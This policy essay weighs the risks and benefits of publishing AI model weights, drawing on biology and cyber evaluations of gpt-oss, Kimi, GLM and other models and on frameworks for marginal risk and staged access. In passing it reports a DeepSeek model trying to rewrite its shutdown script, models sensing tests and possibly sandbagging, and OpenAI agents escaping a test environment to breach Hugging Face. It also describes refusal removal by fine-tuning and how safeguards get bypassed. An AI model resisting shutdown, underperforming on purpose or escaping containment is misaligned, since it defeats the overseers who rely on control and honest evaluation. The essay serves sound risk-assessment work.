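| Gryphon Free Response | Write long answers about stages of a biological attack | Above human experts, below o3, level with the open models |
| TroubleshootingBench | Diagnose failures in unpublished procedures | Below o3 and human experts, above the open models |
| Professional hacking puzzles | Break into a deliberately flawed program or system | Below o3, little better than before modification |
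| Cyber ranges | Attack a simulated network from start to finish | No successes without hints, as with o3 |

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more biology tests. On average the modified model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

In biology, most of the improvement came from removing refusals and from browsing, so a much poorer attacker than the one OpenAI imagined might get a good part of the same benefit. In cybersecurity, the extra training achieved very little. The model had never refused the cyber tasks, and it usually failed for more general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up on a promising approach. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. A well-funded attacker could make that many attempts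 when searching a copy of some software for flaws, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the modified model did not reach High capability in either field. On most biology tests, some other open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. OpenAI published the weights, though Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that doing so might add slightly to the biological capability that was already freely available.

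OpenAI did not modify the other open models in the same way, so it probably underestimated what attackers could already do with them, and gpt-oss may have added less danger than the comparison suggests. But OpenAI also had limited training data and simple tools, so a real attacker might have got more out of gpt-oss than it did.

The use of o3 as the yardstick is a bigger worry. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models and reviewed the study's methods for OpenAI, notes that o3 was itself close to the High threshold, having beaten the experts on three of four biology tests. A model level with o3 would therefore be just below the threshold, but nobody outside OpenAI knew where the threshold was. METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reported adopting nine. One of the most urgent was to publish clear criteria for High capability. OpenAI replied that it decides through "a holistic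 process" and later said that it had set thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but it did not reveal them.

OpenAI specified what kind of attacker it was concerned about, modified the model, compared it with others and let outsiders criticise the method, which is more than almost any other developer has done. But if the scores had been ten points higher, nobody outside the company could have judged whether it should have withheld the model.

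### Open models since gpt-oss

Those scores are now out of date. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and AISI tested it with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in AISI's simulated attack, and all 32 in one of ten attempts. OpenAI used different and smaller simulated networks in 2025, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Still, no model in the gpt-oss study could finish any of those networks unaided, and a year later an open-weight model could attack a small, weakly defended company by itself once someone gave it a way in.

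AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published in November, did about as well as Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, on three new cyber ranges with stronger defences. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range. Some developers have also concluded that their own models are good at hacking. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that Z.ai thought GLM-5.3 good enough at finding and exploiting security flaws to warrant delaying the publication of its weights for two weeks.

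Wallace and colleagues had expected something like this, writing that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models might reach High capability. Like Bengio and colleagues, they also warned that small increases in risk could add up. A developer that cites the gpt-oss result in 2026 to justify publishing a model is relying on a test of a much weaker model.

### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

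*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* is an attempt to turn such evidence into a decision. Concordia AI and Z.ai sort what a developer needs to know under four headings:

- **Deployment environment** is where and under what conditions people will use the model. With published weights this could be anywhere, from a hospital to a criminal's own server.
- **Threat source** is whoever or whatever might set off the harm, including attackers, careless users and faults in the model itself.
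- **Enabling capability** is what the model can do without safeguards. For open weights, the framework measures it by what a well-resourced actor could extract through fine-tuning.
- **Societal resilience** is how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm, for example because companies that make DNA to order check what their customers want.

The framework then divides the people who might misuse a model into four tiers. Ordinary users don't change the weights and use tricks and tools that others have published. Skilled developers can fine-tune a model on a single machine with publicly available methods. Professional teams can fully retrain a model and build other software around it. Well-resourced actors have expertise, data and computing power comparable to an AI developer's. The attacker in the gpt-oss study would fall between the professional team and the well-resourced actor.

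A professional team can alter an open-weight model and pass it on to ordinary users, so a developer should not assess each tier separately. When assessing ordinary users, the developer should consider what they could do with the most dangerous version that anyone is likely to share.

The developer uses all this to place the model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the risk is broadly acceptable even if someone removes the safeguards or retrains the model maliciously, and the developer may publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with precautions, so the developer releases the model in stages, restricts it to vetted researchers, or hosts it while deciding what to do about the weights. A model is in the red zone if it crosses a red line, meaning an outcome the developer treats as unacceptable. The developer then suspends the model's release until it has evaluated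 the model again. If the zones are read alongside the 2023 recommendation, the default against open-sourcing applies to models in the yellow and red zones.

The scheme improves on a simple choice between safe and dangerous, and it asks for a worst-case judgement even in the green zone. But its list of risks leaves out loss of control, meaning an AI system that escapes human direction, because Concordia AI and Z.ai saw no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes this worse. Yet in late November, according to ChinaTechNews, Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 per cent of tests without the provider's guardrails and in 12 per cent with them. Anyone who runs a downloaded copy can leave those guardrails out. One result of this kind doesn't settle the matter, but loss of control may soon have to be added to the list, as the framework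 promises if evidence appears.

### Whether holistic judgement gives a threshold

The framework recommends a "holistic judgment" rather than setting a pass mark under any of its four headings. A model crosses the threshold when environment, threat source and capability together exceed what society can absorb. This is sensible because a model that helps people find software flaws is more dangerous if companies take a year to fix them than if they take a day, and a score on a hacking test cannot reflect that difference.

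However, the framework has serious problems as a threshold. It has no common unit for comparing a model's capability with a society's resilience, so two careful teams could use the same test results to put the model in different zones. It is also unclear whose resilience counts. The framework refers to the society that receives the model, but published weights reach all societies at once, including those with the weakest defences.

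Some of the framework's rules also depend on how a model compares with its competitors. It recommends the most intensive evaluation for open models that surpass the best closed ones, and lighter measures for open models well below that level. This saves effort, but a model can help an attacker just as much after a rival releases a better one. If closed models improve quickly enough, an open model could be well behind the best of them and still cross a red line.

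A developer can therefore reasonably use holistic judgement to set a threshold, but it should still set one before testing. For example, it could use all four headings to decide that it will withhold the weights if a modified version of the model completes a particular simulated attack more than once in twenty attempts. This rule could then require it to withhold weights that it wanted to release. METR asks for much the same, ideally with thresholds that the developer publishes and doesn't change for each new model. Where frequent changes to the tests make this impractical, METR suggests that the developer at least show outside reviewers the current thresholds before the evaluation begins. The developer will still need to use judgement when the tests produce a result that nobody foresaw, but it would have to explain any departure from its rule.

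### False alarms and missed dangers

A test can raise a false alarm if its tasks are easier than the real tasks they represent or if the model has seen the answers. An early version of ProtocolQA overestimated what models could do, and OpenAI had to rerun its tests on a corrected version. Before giving gpt-oss a browser for the hacking puzzles, Wallace and colleagues blocked the websites that carried solutions, because models look for shortcuts and can get a high score by looking up the answers without having the skill.

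Missed dangers are harder to rule out, partly for statistical reasons. Kimi K3 completed AISI's simulated attack once in ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10 per cent, an attacker who tried 20 times would have an 88 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. But ten attempts are so few that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from well under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. Even a model that succeeds in a quarter of its attempts will fail ten in a row about 6 per cent of the time, and testers might then record a zero. The average of 17 steps out of 32 doesn't show how often the model completes the attack, which matters because an attacker needs only one complete success.

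Testers may also miss some of what a model can do, and someone may find a better way to draw out its abilities soon after publication. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that existing tests can show an AI system to be dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". His claim is too strong for weak models, because if a model can't manage the easy parts of an attack even after experts have modified it, a developer can be fairly confident that it can't manage the hard parts. But the claim is close to true for models near a threshold. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction, even after extensive testing.

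Another difficulty is that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* warns. For a hosted model, the main fear is that it will behave well during the test and badly afterwards. Good behaviour in a test offers little reassurance about an open model, because an attacker with the weights can change how it behaves. It would be worse if the model deliberately did badly on a test of dangerous skills. Worst-case testing gives some protection, because it includes further training that rewards the model for succeeding at the task, but this may not always work.

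Publishing weights is irreversible, so a developer should accept more false alarms when deciding whether to publish them than it would for a hosted model. It should also report how uncertain its result is, not just that the model passed.

### GLM-5.2 as a test case

Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, five months before the company and Concordia AI published their framework. Z.ai reported no results of its own on the model's cyber capabilities or safeguards. Several outside groups then tested the model, and their results give some basis for judging what a careful reviewer could have concluded.

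CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged GLM-5.2 to be probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. CAISI downloaded the weights, ran the model on its own servers, and measured how far the model could get in turning known flaws in a web browser into working attacks and how many difficult hacking puzzles it could solve.

| Model | Building attacks from known flaws | Hacking puzzles |
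|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open) | 21% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (closed) | 38% | 48% |
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | 41% | 71% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (closed) | 57% | 66% |

CAISI rated GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities overall as level with those of Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The security company Irregular reached a similar view in *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), but found that the model handled difficult individual tasks well and completed none of the long, multi-stage attacks, on which Opus 4.6 and other closed models did better. It often got through the early stages and then failed to build on them. AISI also saw it stall partway through a simulated network, and could not tell whether it lacked hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan. If it lacked only the second, a human attacker might be able to supply the plan.

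GLM-5.2's refusals probably depend on how a request is worded, which would explain why two evaluators' findings seem to conflict. CAISI found that the model refused most requests with an openly malicious purpose but never refused to build an attack when the task stated no malicious purpose. SaferAI, a safety non-profit, found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive cyber or sensitive biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test. Whether GLM-5.2 refuses makes little difference to a finding about its published weights, because anyone who wants to remove the refusals can do so.

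The cybersecurity evidence suggests that the model would save a skilled attacker time but could not reliably carry out a major attack alone. That is probably short of a significant threat in the 2023 sense, which refers to successful attacks on critical national infrastructure. But CAISI tested no version with the built-in safeguards removed, and AISI thinks it slightly underestimated what open models can do because it made no special effort to get the best performance from them. Neither did anything like OpenAI's retraining of gpt-oss.

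The biology results are much more limited. CAISI recorded how often GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions and how detailed its answers were, but not whether they were correct. GLM-5.2 answered less often than other Chinese models and far more often than American ones. A model that confidently gives useless instructions would do badly on this test but pose little danger, while one that answers rarely but accurately could be a serious threat once someone removed its refusals. A reviewer therefore could not determine from these results whether GLM-5.2 posed a significant biological threat. Comparing the answers of a version with its refusals removed to those of experts would have reduced the uncertainty, but before 16 June only Z.ai, or testers it gave access to, could have done that.

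## Weighing the risks of publication against its benefits

A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights has to estimate how much harm and how much benefit publication would add, and then find a way to compare them. Even if a reviewer had established that GLM-5.2 could help someone make a biological weapon, this would not have settled whether Z.ai should publish it. If an attacker could get the same help from a search engine, or from a model that anyone could already download, keeping the weights private would have prevented very little harm. Publication also has considerable benefits, some of which hosted access cannot provide.

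### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) presents the best-known method for estimating the added harm. It defines marginal risk as how much open models raise the risk of deliberate misuse beyond that posed by closed models or older technologies, such as web search.

Kapoor and colleagues criticize an October 2023 study in which MIT researchers looked at what an attacker could learn from an open language model about making pandemic pathogens. The researchers recommended what amounted to a ban on open models without checking what the attacker could learn online. OpenAI and the research institute RAND each made that comparison, and neither found that people with a language model did significantly better than people with only the internet.

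The method has six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would attack, how, and with what resources.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist already, such as spam filters and criminal laws.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk despite those defences.
5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

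Kapoor and colleagues found that the marginal risk of open models was low for hacking but considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Hackers had automated tools for finding software flaws long before language models, and defenders used the same tools to find and fix the flaws first. In early 2024 there was no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models for this. People had long made fake sexual images with Photoshop, but a fine-tuned open model lets someone with no skill make them of a particular person, often on a phone or laptop. Such images had already harmed people, and good defences were hard to find.

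The conclusion about software flaws rested on the assumption that the balance between attackers and defenders would not change dramatically as models improved. An open model has since completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack, so that conclusion is no longer safe to rely on. As Kapoor and colleagues themselves say, marginal risk needs to be estimated again for each generation of models.

They also applied their steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six were incomplete, including Seger and colleagues' analysis of cyberattacks. An incomplete study may still be right, but it has not shown that open models add risk. Whether it supports the case for or against open release depends on who bears the burden of proof.

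### Three baselines

Marginal risk is the increase in risk over a starting point, so it depends on which starting point is used. Suppose a hypothetical model gives a small group of biology graduates a 5 per cent chance of making a dangerous virus, and its developer will tolerate an increase of up to two percentage points. The model is within that limit only if the group's chance at the starting point was at least 3 per cent.

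| Baseline | Chance of success without the new model | Increase | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, only the internet | 1% | 4 points | Withhold |
| Best open-weight model | 4% | 1 point | Publish |
| Best hosted model, with its safeguards | 2% | 3 points | Withhold |
| Best hosted model, if its safeguards did not exist | 8% | −3 points | Publish |

Comparing the model with no AI measures how much more dangerous AI has made the world, but most of that danger may remain whatever the developer does. Comparing it with the best open model measures what this release would change. Comparing it with hosted models is informative only if the comparison includes their safeguards, because an attacker has to get past them. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that those safeguards always work, so the developer needs to know what attackers can get out of a hosted model in practice.

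How much GLM-5.2 added to existing capabilities depends on which model it is compared with. It was probably the most capable open model at its release, so it added something to what open models could do. It did far worse than Claude Mythos Preview in CAISI's hacking tests, so it seems to have added nothing beyond the best hosted model. But Anthropic could block requests to Claude, which nobody could do for a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2.

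Few studies directly measure what people can do without AI. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a trial that did. The non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks similar to those involved in reconstructing a virus. All three core tasks were completed by 6.6 per cent of those with only the internet, and by 5.2 per cent of those who also had language models from mid-2025, some of which had their biological safeguards removed.

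On this evidence, those models would pass even the strictest comparison. But the percentages correspond to about five people in one group and four in the other, so the models could have raised the true success rate by about six points, nearly doubling it, without the trial detecting the increase. Models have also improved since the trial.

Developers usually prefer to compare their models with other open ones. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the American company Thinking Machines says it mainly asked whether its Inkling models would add material risk beyond that posed by existing open-weight models. It also considered whether Inkling was easier to customise or use, since two models with equal scores may not be equally useful to an attacker. Companies that host their models make similar comparisons. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that version 3.0 of Google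 DeepMind's framework allows the company to justify deploying a model by how little risk it adds relative to competitors.

A developer should measure the risks and benefits of releasing a model against the same baseline. A model that is slightly better than those already available adds little risk, but it also adds little benefit. If the developer counts all the benefits of open models but only the risk that this one adds, almost any release will look worthwhile.

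### How small increases add up

Suppose that each new open model raises the risk of some harm by 5 per cent compared with the model before it. After ten releases, the risk has risen by about 63 per cent (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63), although every developer could truthfully report an increase of only 5 per cent. After twenty, it has risen by about 165 per cent. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, says that highly capable open models now arrive "every few weeks". At one every five weeks, ten releases take less than a year.

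How much a percentage increase in risk matters depends on the size of the original risk. As *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out, a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimates that epidemics started by lone attackers would kill about 2,000 people a year on average without further help from AI. A model release that raised this risk by 5 per cent would add 100 deaths a year, and ten such releases would add about 1,260 if the increases compounded.

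The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this the "boiling frog" problem. Its remedy is to set a tolerable level of risk first and compare each release with it, so that the accepted risk does not rise with each new model. If the limit were 20 per cent above the original level, the fourth release would exceed it, even though that model is no worse relative to its predecessor than the first was.

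The developer of the fourth model could fairly object that withholding it would leave most of the increase in place. The three earlier developers could have objected similarly, since each contributed only a small part of the total. A limit on total risk therefore has to apply to all of them, and a company that looks only at its own release has little reason to respect it. It would be even worse if companies could also count the models they expect their competitors to release, since each could then justify recklessness by predicting that the others will be reckless, as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes.

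The increases need not compound forever. Attackers may run into obstacles that better models do not help with, and defences may improve. If new defences removed about 5 per cent of the risk between releases, the total would stay roughly level. Someone has to check whether this is happening. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends that developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend calls for a different threshold. It would also help if developers reported how every model compares with both the latest open models and those available on a fixed date.

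### What open-sourcing is meant to achieve

Seger and colleagues group the arguments for open-sourcing under three aims: letting outsiders evaluate a model, speeding up beneficial progress, and distributing control over AI. Publishing a model helps with each, but less than experience with ordinary software would suggest.

For outside evaluation, they distinguish simple bugs from complex safety problems. A developer can usually fix a faulty login page without outside help once someone reports it. Publication is more useful for finding unexpected abilities, which people sometimes discover months after release by prompting a model in new ways, connecting it to other software or fine-tuning it. Outsiders will try far more of this than a company's own testers, but some of them are attackers looking for the same abilities.

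Publication also makes scrutiny possible but does not guarantee it. Kapoor and colleagues add that nobody can learn from the weights how the developer treated the workers who labelled its data, and that researchers also need the training data to trace a model's biases to their source.

Seger and colleagues divide progress into three kinds. Publishing a model helps most with developing new applications, because anyone can adapt the model and test it thoroughly inside a finished product. It helps somewhat with safety research, some of which is impossible without the weights, although many outside researchers lack the computing power to run the largest models. It helps least with making the most advanced models more capable, because few organisations can afford to train one. Some people, especially those who worry about extreme risks, dispute that speeding up this last kind of progress is a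 benefit at all.

The third aim, distributing control, is what people usually mean when they say that open-sourcing "democratises" AI. Seger and colleagues identify four different meanings of that word.

| What people want to democratise | What publication contributes | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Outsiders can study and modify a finished model | Training a leading model still takes money, chips, data and rare skills |
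| Use | Developers can adapt a model to local needs | Most people also need a simple interface, which someone has to build |
| Profits | Users avoid the developer's fees, and rivals can compete with it | The developer can build outsiders' improvements into its own products |
| Governance | The AI community gains some influence over how the technology develops | The wider public gains almost none |

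Open-source communities are also fairly uniform in wealth, gender and geography, so giving them power does not give it to everyone. And people can benefit from a model without using it. Seger and colleagues imagine a drug-discovery system that could also design poisons. A laboratory could run it under strict control, and anyone who was ill could take the resulting medicines. But a school that wants to adapt a model to its pupils' language would need to have the model itself to benefit.

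### The fear of concentrated power

Many supporters of open models care less about these benefits than about who will hold power if only a few organizations control the most capable AI. A company that hosts a widely used model decides what the model will discuss, whom it will serve and at what price, and can change these decisions suddenly. Kapoor and colleagues compare this power to the influence of social media platforms over public debate. Emad Mostaque, who led Stability AI when it published the image generator Stable Diffusion, objected to a "centralized, unelected entity controlling the most powerful technology in the world".

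This worry grows as AI becomes more capable. If AI comes to do much of the work of companies, civil services and armies, whoever controls it will need the cooperation of far fewer people. Rulers have always depended on officials and soldiers who might refuse an order. If capable and obedient machines replaced them, a small group might seize power and be very hard to remove. That harm could be as irreversible as publishing a dangerous model, so irreversibility can also be a reason to publish.

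A default against publication could make this worse. It applies to the most powerful models, and the companies that own them decide when it applies. If the danger threshold stays where it is while AI improves, every leading model will eventually exceed it. Public models would then stay below the threshold while private ones kept advancing. The benefit lost by withholding models would grow every year, whereas the earlier worked example fixed it at two units.

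Publishing weights seems a weak remedy for concentrated power over AI, because the owner of a data centre can run thousands of copies of a published model, while an ordinary citizen may be unable to run one. Kapoor and colleagues think open models are unlikely to reduce concentration in computing and specialised chips. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, open models are likely to increase competition among companies that build applications, but their effect on competition among model developers is uncertain.

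Publishing one model also doesn't stop anyone from keeping a better one secret. Anthropic worries about authoritarian governments using AI to achieve permanent military superiority or deep repression. It argues that the most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army. Authoritarian governments can also use open models, including for mass surveillance, which Seger and colleagues list as a possible misuse.

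Publishing a model's weights can itself concentrate power, since one company makes an irreversible choice on everyone's behalf. Seger and colleagues would rather spread influence over the decision through government regulation, citizens' assemblies or oversight boards that the public helps to choose. In principle this is a better way to counter concentrated power than publishing the weights, but companies and governments would have to give up some control, and they may not.

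Open models are also more valuable as insurance than the reply suggests. A country or business that loses access to hosted AI can fall back on a model it has already downloaded. That model has to be reasonably good, but it doesn't have to be the best. As long as open models are only four to seven months behind, delaying a dangerous one by a few months does little to weaken this insurance. Withholding every model above a fixed threshold for years would weaken it a great deal, and anyone who proposes that should offer the public some other protection against the companies and governments that keep the weights.

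### An estimate in deaths

In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, a forum post from June 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt tried to quantify the trade-off. Anthropic had just said it could not rule out that its model Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. Greenblatt estimated that open-weight models with this ability would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year on average than if such models stayed closed and had good safeguards.

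Most of that average comes from a small chance of a pandemic. COVID-19 killed about 30 million people, and Greenblatt thought open models would raise the yearly chance of something similar by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of 0.1 points would cause an average of 30,000 deaths a year, so the full estimate requires an increase about three times as large, or some pandemics much worse than COVID.

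Other estimates are lower. Righetti considers a scenario in which AI enables another 10 per cent of science and engineering graduates to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza and also helps them plan an attack. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert thought the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths would rise from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent if AI matched a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems.

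| Estimate | Extra deaths a year, on average |
|---|---|
| Greenblatt | 100,000 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, if such an epidemic kills 2.5 million | 30,000 |
| Righetti | 12,000 |
| Reviewers of Righetti's report | 6,000 |

The figures measure slightly different things. Righetti counts only attacks by individuals and very small groups, and only Greenblatt tries to isolate the effect of publishing weights. They are also very uncertain. Righetti's range for total deaths with AI's help is 1,200 to 305,000 a year. After learning the results of the Active Site trial, forecasters lowered their median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent.

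Greenblatt valued each life at $1 million to $10 million, which puts the cost of publication at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. To justify that cost, open weights would have to raise economic output by roughly 0.1 to 1 per cent more than hosted access to the same models would. Greenblatt doubted that they would, and judged publication harmful on these considerations alone.

But Greenblatt was more worried about AI escaping human control. Greenblatt put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30 per cent, and the expected share of humanity killed by a takeover or other causes at perhaps 20 per cent. Open weights might reduce this danger by letting researchers outside the companies study models freely and by making the public more aware of what AI can do. Greenblatt concluded that this benefit probably outweighed the deaths from biological weapons.

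This conclusion is fragile. Twenty per cent of humanity is about 1.6 billion people, so 100,000 deaths are one sixteen-thousandth of the expected loss. If a year of open releases reduced the larger danger by more than that fraction, publication would save lives on balance. If it increased the danger by the same fraction, for instance by helping more groups to build powerful AI, the expected deaths from publication would double. Nobody can measure effects that small or be sure of their direction. The argument justifies publication by appealing to a vast imagined harm, but such harms can also justify withholding almost any model.

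Greenblatt did not recommend publication, calling it "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit. But Greenblatt advised people who mainly fear an AI takeover not to campaign against it at this level of capability. Greenblatt expected publication to do more harm than good once models could significantly speed up AI research or survive and copy themselves without human help, but was unsure whether campaigning against it would be wise even then. Greenblatt also thought open weights would have much smaller benefits if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models.

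One commenter replied that safety researchers had barely used the full DeepSeek models and mostly worked with much smaller ones. Greenblatt agreed that the benefit was uncertain but expected researchers to move to larger models. If the commenter is right, a developer could publish its small models and withhold its largest with little loss to safety research.

### Whether one scale can measure both

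Greenblatt could compare deaths with deaths, but a developer also has to weigh a small chance of mass death against cheaper software, better translation and greater independence for millions of people. Maritime regulators faced a similar problem, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. They used airline revenue to estimate how much benefit society gets from aviation for each death it accepts, then applied the same ratio to shipping. Revenue would be a poor measure of the benefit of open weights, because developers give them away.

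Adding up expected deaths also assumes that one accident with a thousand deaths is as bad as a thousand accidents with one death each. Some regulators treat the single large accident as worse. Dutch rules for nuclear power allow a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 for an accident that kills 10 people, but only 1 in a billion for one that kills 1,000. Under these limits, an accident that kills a hundred times as many people has to be ten thousand times less likely.

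This is defensible because a disaster that overwhelms hospitals and governments does damage beyond the deaths it causes. But a developer cannot simply adopt the rule. For an epidemic that killed 2.5 million people, it would allow a chance of about 1 in 6,000 trillion a year. Righetti puts the present chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker at about 1 in 700.

Adding up the benefits and harms also hides who gains and who loses. The benefits of open weights go mainly to people who use them or buy from those who do. An epidemic started with the help of an open model would also kill people who have never used AI, probably most of all in countries with weak health systems, some of which have the most to gain from free models. Image generators that are useful to artists are also used to make fake sexual images, and the victims of those images get nothing in return.

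A common scale is therefore reasonable for modest harms that a society can absorb and compensate. For catastrophes, it is better to set a limit on total risk first and weigh benefits against marginal risk only below that limit. Many industries do something similar. They reject any risk above a certain level, and in a range below it they must reduce the risk as far as is reasonable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* adds that benefits should count when setting the limit but not when applying it. Otherwise a developer could use the benefits of its product to justify exceeding the limit.

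The same paper argues that regulators should set such limits where possible, because companies do not bear most of the harm. Greenblatt would also want an impartial body, such as a representative citizens' assembly, to decide whether to publish a model that could help amateurs make biological weapons. Even a national regulator or assembly would be deciding partly for people in other countries, because the weights would reach them too.

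## Ways to release a model without publishing its weights

A developer can let people use a model without publishing its weights. It can run the model on its own servers, give copies to a few selected users, withhold particular abilities, or widen access in stages. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) treats staged release and structured access, in which the developer mediates every use, as ordinary risk controls alongside independent audits. Developers often combine these methods, which differ in the control the developer keeps and in how they can fail.

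### Hosted access

With hosted access, the developer can log use, filter requests and shut off access, controls it would give up by publishing the weights. Anthropic, for example, automatically screens questions to its closed models for signs of hacking or weapons work and can close a customer's account, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. If someone discovers a dangerous use that nobody had tested for, the developer can try to block it for every user the same day.

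Users of a hosted model depend on its provider. Commey notes that the provider may see everything its customers type and that price or eligibility rules can shut people out. Being shut out matters a good deal to a security team in a country the provider does not serve.

Attackers can get past a hosted model's safeguards by wording requests cleverly, opening accounts under false names or buying access from a reseller, but the developer can respond once it notices. Filters that are too strict turn away people who need the model to protect themselves, and the developer may never hear about it.

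### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face ran into such filters in July 2026, when it asked American models to help investigate its breach and they refused. The intruders were OpenAI agents that had escaped from ExploitGym, a test environment where models try to build working attacks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Axios reported that Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai. Hugging Face could run it on its own machines without a provider's filter.

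The refusals are understandable because a filter has little besides the text to distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Forensic work involves showing a model real attack code and asking what it does and how it got in, and an attacker who wanted to improve the code would ask much the same questions. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 because it would answer, though the models that refused were probably more capable. CAISI put GLM-5.2's overall capabilities level with those of GPT-5.2, which was about seven months old by then.

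The case is a strong counterexample to the idea that hosted access preserves nearly all of a model's benefits. One of the obvious companies to ask for help had also built the attacker. More generally, a company under attack needs help quickly, and its logs may contain passwords and customer data that it does not want to send to anyone else.

But the case does not show that developers should publish every model they make. GLM-5.2 was some months behind the frontier, and the evidence suggests that it did not pose a significant threat in cybersecurity. A default against open-sourcing only models that pose such a threat would have allowed its release, at least on cybersecurity grounds. However, investigators may need a model roughly as good as the attacker's. If attackers' tools improve while public models stay below a fixed threshold, future victims may have no suitable model to download.

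### Vetted access for sensitive uses

Under vetted access, a developer approves investigators in advance. They prove who they are and what they do, and the developer relaxes certain filters for their accounts. OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before using the models that are best at building attacks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The developer still holds the weights and can read the logs, so it can withdraw its approval from anyone who misbehaves.

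The check mainly harms honest people who fail it. Suppose that 10,000 people apply, ten of them criminals, and that the host catches nine in ten criminals but wrongly rejects one in twenty honest applicants. One criminal gets in, and the host turns away about 500 honest people. Those rejected are likely to be the people who find it hardest to document their honesty, such as freelance researchers and volunteers who maintain free software. A looser check would admit more of them, but also more criminals.

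Vetting also takes time, which a company does not have during a breach. Hugging Face would have been easy to approve, but the approval would have had to come before July. A host could enrol likely victims, such as hospitals and software platforms, before they need help. Even then, a criminal who stole an approved customer's password would also get the relaxed filters.

### Research access deeper than a chat interface

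Safety researchers often need to see how a model works, but a chat interface shows them only its answers. Deeper access might include the probability the model gives to each possible next word and the numbers its layers compute. It might also let researchers fine-tune the model or study a version from before the developer trained it to refuse requests. A developer can offer all this by letting researchers run experiments on its machines, without giving them a copy of the model.

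If companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models, outsiders could run tests on them similar to OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss. This access would weaken one argument for publishing weights, since Greenblatt expected open weights to do much less good if researchers had it.

Researchers who rely on a developer for access to its model lack independence. The developer decides who gets in, which experiments to allow and when the access ends, and researchers who hope for a renewal have a reason to soften their criticism. A guaranteed right to publish would help, and so would having a third party choose the researchers. Access also carries a technical risk, because detailed outputs are useful to anyone trying to copy the model, so a developer has to trust these researchers more than it trusts ordinary customers.

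### Downloads for approved users

A developer can also send the weights to a university, hospital or security company that has signed an agreement. The recipient can study, adapt and run the model in private for as long as it likes, so it benefits nearly as much as it would if the weights were published. The developer chooses who receives a copy and on what terms, but once it has sent the weights, it has to rely on the contract.

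Sharing the weights only with selected recipients fails if the weights leak, and a single leak can make them public, as happened with Meta's LLaMA. Suppose each recipient has a 1 per cent chance of leaking the file in a given year, through theft, carelessness or a belief that the weights should be public. The chance of at least one leak that year is about 10 per cent with ten recipients, 63 per cent with 100 and 95 per cent with 300.

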